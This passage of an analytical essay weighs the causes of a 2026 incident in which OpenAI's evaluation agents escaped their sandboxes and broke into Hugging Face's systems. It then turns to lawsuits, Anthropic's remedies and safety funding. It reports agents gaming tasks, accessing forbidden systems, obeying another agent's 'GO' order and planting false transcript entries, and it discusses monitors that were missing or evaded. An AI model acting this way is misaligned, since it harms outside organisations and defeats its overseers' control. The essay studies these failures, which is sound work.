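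Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its research computers, which agents had also broken into. The break-in at OpenAI needs a separate analysis, so the event to explain here is the agents' entry into Hugging Face's systems.

### Cheating and persistence learned in training

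The attack was misbehaviour, because the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues sampled transcripts and found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. In that sample, they found no agent that believed the attack was an intended part of the exercise.

This behaviour probably came from training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the main model involved, it found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it. This was specification gaming, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up on an exercise.

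About 95% of the agents involved ran on this research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some safeguards switched off, so the habit extended beyond one prototype.

The agents did hold one false belief, that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers, and because OpenAI's grader made no such check, they could have passed by submitting them. This mistake explains why they kept looking, but not why they attacked another company, since being wrong about the grading gave them no reason to think that company's servers were part of the test.

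The situation did not force the agents to attack either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". They were a small minority, as over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. A model without the learned disposition would probably have behaved more like the few that refused, so the disposition passes the but-for test.

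The main gap in this evidence is the lack of replays, because OpenAI locked the research model away after the incident and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. They relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. In Anthropic's incidents, chains of thought were a poor guide to why Mythos 5 acted as it did. The written reasoning is somewhat more convincing in the Hugging Face case, because the agents acknowledged breaking the rules instead of arguing that the rules didn't apply.

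### Tasks with no known solution

Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700). If agents had discussed unsolved exercises only as often as solved ones, the number of exercises discussed would have been about 91% lower.

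That 91% is an attributable fraction for discussion, and the fraction for the attack could be quite different. The calculation also assumes that messages about one exercise did not draw in agents working on others, but they clearly did. Still, the unsolved exercises were probably a but-for cause, because an agent that solves its exercise has no reason to look for help. The first messages between agents, in May, also came from stuck agents, which could not reach a file they needed.

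Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of the exercises cannot be solved by the permitted route. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, perhaps because models sometimes reached a correct answer by a forbidden route.

### Warnings and missing monitors

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack began on 11 July.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
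|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team saw it, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant it was |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | Let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared server | Took the server offline, closed the known flaws and rebuilt it |
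| 7 July | No new warning | Restarted the evaluations |

In July, staff closed the software flaws they knew about, but agents got back on the internet by another route within about a day of the restart. Any single flaw would therefore probably fail the but-for test, because the agents could find another.

Keeping the evaluations paused would have prevented this attack, since almost all the agents involved started after the restart. That makes the decision to restart a but-for cause. Leaders would probably have waited if they had received the earlier warnings, though this is unproven. If so, the failure to pass the warnings on was also a but-for cause. An investigator using CAST would call that failure missing feedback, because the people who controlled the restart lacked information that others in the company had.

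OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its training runs but did not use them on this evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. An alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the run, and they had let it continue after an alert on 27 June. If there was an 85% chance of a timely alert and a 75% chance that staff would have acted on it, there is a 64% chance that the missing monitors were a but-for cause.

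Hugging Face's own weaknesses are harder to assess. The agents needed a flaw to get in, but they had already shown that they could find a new one when an old one was closed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Faster detection by Hugging Face would have limited the damage but would not have kept the agents out.

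### An attributable fraction above 99%

OpenAI had also run the evaluation without its production setup, the system prompt and surrounding software used in its commercial products. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Adding the production setup cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The risk with the setup (p₀) was therefore less than 1% of the risk without it (p₁), and the attributable fraction for the missing setup, 1 − p₀/p₁, was above 99% in that test.

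The fractions attributable to the test setup and to the model's learned habits can overlap, as with the blackout, so a fraction above 99% for the setup doesn't leave less than 1% for the model. Suppose a model broke out in 400 of 1,000 runs with the test setup and in 3 of 1,000 with the production setup. The attributable fraction for the test setup would be above 99%. If a model without the learned habits also broke out in only 3 of 1,000 runs with the test setup, the attributable fraction for the habits would be above 99% too. Also, an instruction to stay within bounds can only suppress behaviour that the model would otherwise show.

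The fraction for one run may also be very different from the fraction for the whole incident, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents acted independently and each had a 1% chance of breaking out. About 100 would do so, and at least one break-out would be almost certain. Cutting each agent's chance to 0.01% would still leave a 63% chance of at least one break-out. The attributable fraction is therefore 99% for a break-out by a given agent, but only 37% for at least one break-out among all 10,000.

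The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared credentials and techniques, so the attack probably needed more than one of them, and the true fraction for the intrusion could be well above 37%. But one agent's message could also recruit hundreds of others, and the published result doesn't show whether the production setup would have stopped that.

The result has other weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary and says the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. It names the ChatGPT setup in one passage and the setup for Codex, the company's coding tool, in another, but neither passage names the model. The model tested may not have been the one that led the attack because, according to Wijk and colleagues, even OpenAI's researchers no longer had access to that one.

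### The accounts side by side

The parties to the incident have published different explanations. Two of them, the state of California and the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), are suing OpenAI.

| Party | What the agents wanted | What it blames or emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solutions to their exercises, and a way to satisfy the grader | Misalignment, missing safeguards and a weak response to warnings |
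| METR and Redwood Research | Mainly information about the grader | Impossible exercises and cooperation between agents |
| Hugging Face | Answers to the test | An autonomous attack by agents |
| California | To complete their assigned tasks | OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without proper safeguards |
| LASST | Not central to its claim | OpenAI, as both developer and user of the agents |

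The disagreement about motive is smaller than it looks. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the grader, and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or attempts was the main motive for about 30. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives were often hard to separate.

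Both motives are forms of cheating, so either one supports the finding of misalignment, but the remedy depends on the motive. Hiding the answers would not have helped much, because the agents already had a way to generate them. Telling the agents that nobody would check their method might have prevented the attack, but it would have let them pass by cheating, and OpenAI would have overestimated their abilities.

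OpenAI's report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. Even if the combination was rare, the individual events were not, since the company's own timeline records agents leaving unauthorised messages or breaking out in May, June and July.

### How independent the outside review was

METR's unpaid review is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but it covers only part of the case. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed seven questions with the company. OpenAI had asked them to add one of these, which was whether the nature of the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. They found that it had, which suits OpenAI because it draws attention to the environment. OpenAI's own figures on the unsolved exercises also support this finding.

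The review did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, so the evidence on those factors comes almost entirely from the company.

The volume of records was another problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them. These readers made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries the attacking agents had created, though the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

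OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review. The investigators disclose in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A reader can reasonably rely on their counts and their account of the agents' conduct, but less on their tone and choice of emphasis.

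### Growth before safety

California's complaint adds a structural factor. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. The published accounts contain nothing like the manager's email in the power-company case, so commercial pressure is still only an alleged cause. To support the allegation, an investigator would need to know why OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July and why it had not extended its monitors to them.

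OpenAI's reply to the suit also makes a structural claim. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is partly true. That same summer, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by models from more than one company.

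But a problem every lab faces can still have a local cause, as with the Uber crash. OpenAI could have used the monitors it had and kept the evaluations paused.

Another lawsuit applies the structural argument to the whole industry. On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If every lab faces the same problem, a rule that binds all of them makes more sense than an order against one, though that rule need not be a complete halt.

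### Whether anyone misused the agents

The only targets OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack were practice ones. Wijk and colleagues found that nearly all, and possibly all, of the agents involved began with ExploitGym exercises. No published evidence suggests that a person directed the attack, so misuse should not be on the list of causes.

The closest thing to misuse was agents giving orders to other agents. Of the 100 agents whose reasons Wijk and colleagues classified, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. OpenAI describes one exchange in which an agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then continued after another agent posted "GO". Because an agent posted that message, the order counts as misbehaviour, and the agents' readiness to obey it is further evidence of misalignment. If a criminal had posted it, the record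 would have to include misuse.

OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents like this one. A future attack could leave very similar logs but begin with a human order, so an investigator should trace the first instruction before ruling out misuse.

### What the lawsuits have to prove

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the claim relies on a California computer-crime law against accessing systems "knowingly and without permission". LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

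Section 1714.46 does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said that hacking a website violates hacking law only if the person does it knowingly. LASST could argue that some staff had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet, but that is not the same as knowing that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

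California's suit, filed on 16 November, may be easier to prove because it concerns OpenAI's general practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. California could probably win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without proving that this caused the intrusion, so a verdict might settle little about causation.

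The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the court could count them differently. The requests for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits matter much more. In early December, the suit was less than three weeks old and its claims were still allegations.

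Pennsylvania's attorney general joined fifteen other states' attorneys general who had already demanded answers from OpenAI. The press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI says it used the model only internally. The model's conduct is pre-deployment on the AI Risk Repository's timing scale, but a coder working from the press release would record it as post-deployment.

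### The multi-label record

The record below has a row for each factor, with separate confidence figures for whether it was present and whether it was a but-for cause. The percentages are judgements based on the public evidence, and another analyst could reasonably differ by ten points or more on most of the figures in the last column.

| Factor | Label | Present | But-for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
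| Agents left their sandboxes without authorisation | Misbehaviour | 99% | 99% |
| Habits of cheating and persistence from training | Misalignment | 90% | 85% |
| Exercises with no known solution | Faulty environment | 99% | 75% |
| Warnings that did not reach the people who approved the restart | Structural factor, inside OpenAI | 90% | 70% |
| No chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluation | Developer's omission | 99% | 64% |
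| No production system prompt or software | Developer's decision | 99% | 55% |
| Exposed credentials and software flaws at Hugging Face | Faulty environment | 99% | 50% |
| Commercial pressure on a relevant decision | Structural factor, alleged | 50% | 20% |
| A person directing the attack | Misuse, not recorded as a cause | 1% | 1% |

The missing monitors and production setup have their own labels because they were a company's choices. Calling them structural would assume that pressure explains those choices, which nobody has yet shown. The production setup gets only 55%, even though its attributable fraction is over 99%, because the higher figure describes single runs of an unnamed model.

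New evidence could change the figures for commercial pressure more than any others in the table. Internal messages about the 7 July restart might show that staff were trying to meet a release date, or that they thought they had fixed the problem. California could obtain such messages if its case reaches the discovery stage.

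## Setting safety research priorities from the findings

How much a factor contributed to a past disaster doesn't determine how easily anyone could remove it from the next one. The cause with the highest figure in a record like the one for Hugging Face may therefore not be the best use of a research funder's money.

### Why the largest share need not come first

Suppose that a year of a team's work has a 5% chance of removing the gang's order (M) from the power-company case, a 20% chance of removing the agent's overreach (A) and a 10% chance of removing the competitive pressure (P). The value of the work on each cause is the chance of removing it multiplied by the risk that would disappear with it.

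| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if removed | Chance that one unit removes it | Expected fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 39.7% | 0.55 | 5% | 0.0275 |
| A | 34.7% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.10 |
| P | 25.6% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.04 |

Shapley shares ranked the factors M, A, P, but the value of spending on them ranks A, P, M. The gang's order (M) has the largest share, yet spending on it does the least good. Attributable fractions would mislead a funder in the same way, because they measure the effect of removing a factor completely, which one unit of effort seldom does.

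The three chances are guesses, but A stays first unless one unit has more than a 25% chance of removing P or more than an 18% chance of removing M. A also stays first if the overreach exists only because of the pressure. Removing P would then cut the risk from 0.60 to 0.02, but one unit has only a 10% chance of doing so, so the expected fall is 0.058.

Fixing one factor also lowers the value of work on the others. Removing P cuts the risk by 0.40 if the agent still overreaches, but by only 0.08 if it no longer does. Work on competitive pressure is therefore worth most to a funder who doubts that alignment work will succeed.

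### What a single case leaves out

The figure for A comes from repairing one agent. Suppose five developers each have an agent in the same situation. Retraining one of the agents prevents 0.10 blackouts on average. A campaign for a law requiring the overreach test might still have only a 10% chance of success, but it would prevent 0.20 on average because the law would ease the pressure on all five developers. Work on P prevents more blackouts than work on A once it covers three such situations. Investigating one blackout can't show how many developers are in the same situation, which is a good reason to code many incidents in the same way.

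The chance of success also depends on how many people are already working on a problem. If a hundred teams have been trying to stop agents from overreaching, they have probably already tried the easier ideas. If the next team has a 7% chance of success instead of 20%, the expected fall is 0.035, slightly less than for P.

Some of the best remedies may not target any single factor. Suppose one unit of effort has a 20% chance of producing an alarm that stops any unauthorised program at the edge of the supply systems. The alarm would work regardless of what the gang wanted or how the developer had trained the agent, so the expected fall is 0.12, the highest so far. The shares did not reflect this because the missing alarm was not on the list of factors.

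In the Hugging Face record, the missing monitors ranked below the agents' learned habits as a likely cause. But OpenAI only needed to extend monitors it already had, whereas nobody has a reliable way to train out such habits.

Specialists also rate this kind of work highly. *Expert Survey* asked 53 people to judge 105 areas of technical safety and security research on importance and tractability. Several of the most promising directions involved early warning and monitoring, though few people can know 105 areas well. Importance and tractability are much closer to the last column of the table than a share of blame is.

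### What Anthropic fixed after each diagnosis

Anthropic's change of mind about its three incidents suggests how much a label affects the choice of remedy. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, and nearly all its remedies concerned how it ran tests. By the end of August, it had also named two alignment failures, and its list of remedies included changes to training.

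| Area | Announced in July | Reported at the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments | Secure the whole evaluation process | Stronger isolation for high-risk cybersecurity tests, and software that blocks escape attempts as they happen |
| Outside partners | More rigorous checks on vendors | No internet by default, proof that each exercise can be solved, and limits stated in every prompt |
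| Monitoring | Continuous review of test transcripts | Review extended to most internal use of agents |
| Training | More work on the lengths Mythos 5 went to | Higher-risk training environments paused for several weeks, with some still awaiting manual review |

A training environment here is a set of simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A company has little reason to pause its training environments if it attributes a failure to operational causes, so the choice of label probably made some difference.

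The comparison is far from a clean experiment, though. The UK's AI Security Institute reported its own incident with Mythos 5 between the two statements, and Anthropic had another month to investigate. Much of Anthropic's work on training also came before any of this, so it evidently didn't depend on how a disaster was labelled. In February the company threw away three days of training on an earlier model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

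Several of the August remedies would have made sense under either diagnosis. Stating the limits in the prompt both corrects a misleading test and restrains a reckless model. Checking that an exercise can be solved removes a common reason for agents to look outside it.

The alignment diagnosis made one experiment more relevant. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Flawed training tasks can therefore produce such behaviour, so repairing them is a plausible way to prevent it. The experiment doesn't establish that flawed tasks caused the July incidents, and Anthropic offers them only as a partial explanation.

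### How research divides among the labels

To judge which work is neglected, a funder needs to know how much already goes to misuse, misalignment and structural problems. The counts published in 2025 and 2026 mostly use other categories, so the totals for these three depend heavily on how one converts the counts.

The most detailed is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found 2,182 safety papers, and their share of the total rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over that period. Silva gave each safety paper a single main subject. The next table sorts those subjects roughly under the three labels, which Silva did not do.

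| Label | Subjects placed under it | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Attacking models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), resisting hostile inputs, safeguards, biological risk | 674 | 31% |
| Misalignment | Alignment training, supervising AI on hard tasks, theory of agents, scheming, control, models deliberately made to misbehave for study | 567 | 26% |
| Structural | Policy and governance, strategy and forecasting | 27 | 1% |
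| Several or none | Interpretability, evaluations of harm, monitoring, auditing and others | 914 | 42% |

Interpretability accounts for 761 of the papers in the last row. Many people study a model's internals to detect bad goals, and if all 761 were counted under misalignment, misalignment's share would be 61%. But alignment training includes teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, which protects against misuse. If the 398 alignment training papers were moved to misuse instead, misalignment's share would be 8%. Someone could therefore choose a reasonable rule to argue either that misalignment is neglected or that it gets too much attention.

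The structural total is small under any of these rules. Silva classified another 183 papers on governance and law as AI ethics, and adding them would bring the total only to 210. But economists and lawyers seldom publish at machine-learning conferences, so the small total is weak evidence that few people study competitive pressure.

How "safety" is defined matters just as much. Silva compared these results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, which used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers they labeled as safety, Silva's method counted only 27%. The difference is mainly one of definition, since when a second language model applied Silva's definitions, the two models' labels closely matched on which papers to keep as safety or ethics (kappa of 0.89).

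Silva also found only 28 papers mainly about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. That number may understate the work on these topics, because a paper that detects deception by studying a model's internals may be classed only as interpretability. The collection also leaves out workshop papers and reports that companies publish themselves, such as Anthropic's investigations.

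Very little of this safety research starts from the kind of evidence that an incident investigation produces, which is worrying for anyone hoping to learn from disasters. Only 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system, while 94% relied on automated measurements. Among the ethics papers, about 5% used evidence from deployed systems and about 5% included audits.

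Silva argues that the safety label affects whose harm researchers study. Of 254 papers about race, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. Some of the papers found that toxic-language filters, themselves a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English, but presented the work as ethics. Silva's definitions class most work on social bias as ethics, which partly explains the split between the two fields, but the vocabulary count does not depend on those definitions. A funder who considers only work labeled "safety" could miss research on the side effects of safety measures.

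Counting research by risk instead of by method gives a different result. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) records 21 instances of research on weapons design, 40 on cyberattacks and 20 on political destabilisation and coups. These three kinds of misuse total 81, compared with 114 for risks that build up gradually across society. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) has no separate count for misuse, because it placed each paper in one of eight groups and one group combines misuse with privacy and hostile attacks on models.

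The same difficulty affects opinion surveys. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 11% were most worried about "malicious use", 10% about "misuse" and 3% about a threat to human existence. Combining the first two answers would put misuse at 21%, much more prominent than it looks when they are listed separately.

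### Where the money goes

Funding totals are even harder to divide. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave $400 million in 2025. The funding platform Manifund gives two other totals for that year, $351 million by Coefficient Giving's own account and $324.3 million in the public database for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund. The highest and lowest figures differ by more than the $60 million that the bulletin lists for the next-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy.

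None of these totals separates work on misuse, misalignment and structural failure, though some funders describe their preferences. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, lists preventing misuse among its aims. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours speed limits on AI development and liability laws, which are structural remedies. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each of the 89 organisations the fund supported to one or two areas after looking at their websites. It put 86% of the money under AI, but that heading would cover both a group lobbying for liability laws and one studying models' internals.

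A funder also cannot safely judge how much money a subject receives by counting its papers. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions from 2005 to 2026, found that funding and research attention rarely rise or fall together, and that one tends to follow the other by years. A subject with few papers today may therefore already have a large grant.

### Whether better alignment helps criminals

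A funder who prioritizes research on the agent's overreach should also ask whether that work would help the gang. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that preventing misalignment can conflict with preventing misuse, particularly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI with the wrong goals might try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal, but one that reliably does what its operators want would give them that power instead. Criminals can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing something else, so making the system reliable removes an obstacle to misuse.

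"Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff" argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It bases this on how the techniques work in practice, not on the meaning of "alignment", since an AGI that served the interests of everyone whose interests count would have nobody left to harm. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful and honest. They also train it to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get round the refusals, and a small amount of further training can undo them. A developer, or a government that controls one, can use the same methods to give the model new goals.

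One might weigh the two effects using the power-company figures. One unit of work on the overreach lowers the chance of a $900 million blackout by 0.10, which is worth $90 million. If obedient agents attracted more extortionists, each extra attack on billing computers would cost about $20 million, so the work would do more harm than good only if it led to at least five extra attacks. With an AGI, a single extra case of misuse could be catastrophic, so the same work might do more harm than good.

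One reply is that misalignment can make misuse easier. To satisfy a grader, the model that Anthropic trained on flawed environments also gave advice on building biological weapons. Better training tasks might therefore have reduced both dangers. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a simulation in which the model was trying to get a high score, but it is a reason not to treat the conflict as a general rule.

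Another reply is that a sufficiently capable AGI could refuse to be misused. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this might work if resisting misuse were among its goals. They doubt developers would reliably build it that way, because customers want an assistant that does as they ask. Safety researchers also want systems that accept correction, and such a system might also accept correction from the wrong person.

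They see more promise in work that keeps a model's behaviour stable under hostile inputs, and in control methods, which are safeguards designed to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. They also expect many social measures to reduce both risks, including slower races between developers, outside assessments before release and clearer liability. If they are right, the table understates the value of work on competitive pressure, because it counts only the blackouts that such work would prevent. Other social measures may still reduce one risk while increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights, for example, helps both independent safety researchers and criminals.

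Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and do not recommend abandoning alignment. They propose that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of how somebody could misuse the technique. It seems reasonable for a funder to ask for the same assessment. The worry has some support among people who set priorities. A comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that attendees heavily upvoted memos calling for more attention to risks from aligned AI.

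### Planning with or without the categories

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) shows what can go wrong when people turn categories of risk directly into priorities. In August 2020, the survey asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each scenario was to be the cause. Seventy-five replied. The median probabilities for the five named scenarios (war, misuse and three versions of misaligned AI) all lay between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" got 20%. Despite the similar medians, respondents disagreed deeply, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them. The answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and every incident of 2026.

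Two years later a reader, Maxime Riche, matched each scenario to a field of research and calculated that work on cooperation would be only about half as valuable as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke replied that fields and scenarios don't match one to one, because better cooperation could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful. Another reply explained that *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* covered what might go wrong but not what to do about it.

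Clarke's reply is the best argument for dropping the categories from research planning. The alarm at the supply systems belongs to no single category, and Anthropic's checks on its exercises would be useful under several. Separate budgets can leave such projects without an obvious funder. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, has offered grants of up to £200,000 through a Challenge Fund for fields such as cyberattacks and AI misuse. It also leads a separate Alignment Project, which is supporting four Canadian teams with up to $165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). A team studying how criminal orders trigger an agent's learned habits would have to decide whether to emphasise misuse or misalignment.

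The argument for keeping the categories is practical. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because defending against a hostile person takes very different measures from defending against a hostile AI system. Someone who can trace an extortion gang's payments probably can't redesign a training environment, and people with either skill are unlikely to know how to draft a law that binds rival developers. The work also falls to different institutions, since only a developer can retrain its own model, while a legislature can require every developer to run a test. A funder with no categories might not notice that its panel included only machine-learning engineers.

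But people can also use a category as a reason to leave work to others. Shah and colleagues point out that structural risks often need a tailored approach, and DeepMind's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. That focus is sensible for one developer, which can't regulate its competitors. But if public funders copied it, nobody would be responsible for addressing structural causes such as the rival's launch.

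A funder can get most of the benefit of both approaches by first comparing projects by how much risk each is likely to remove, listing every factor the project would affect. It would then use the categories to choose reviewers and to look for areas that nobody is covering. For the alarm, the reviewers should include a machine-learning researcher, a security specialist and someone who runs an electricity network. A panel that considered only misuse might well reject the alarm, because the gang could still disable the billing computers and demand money.
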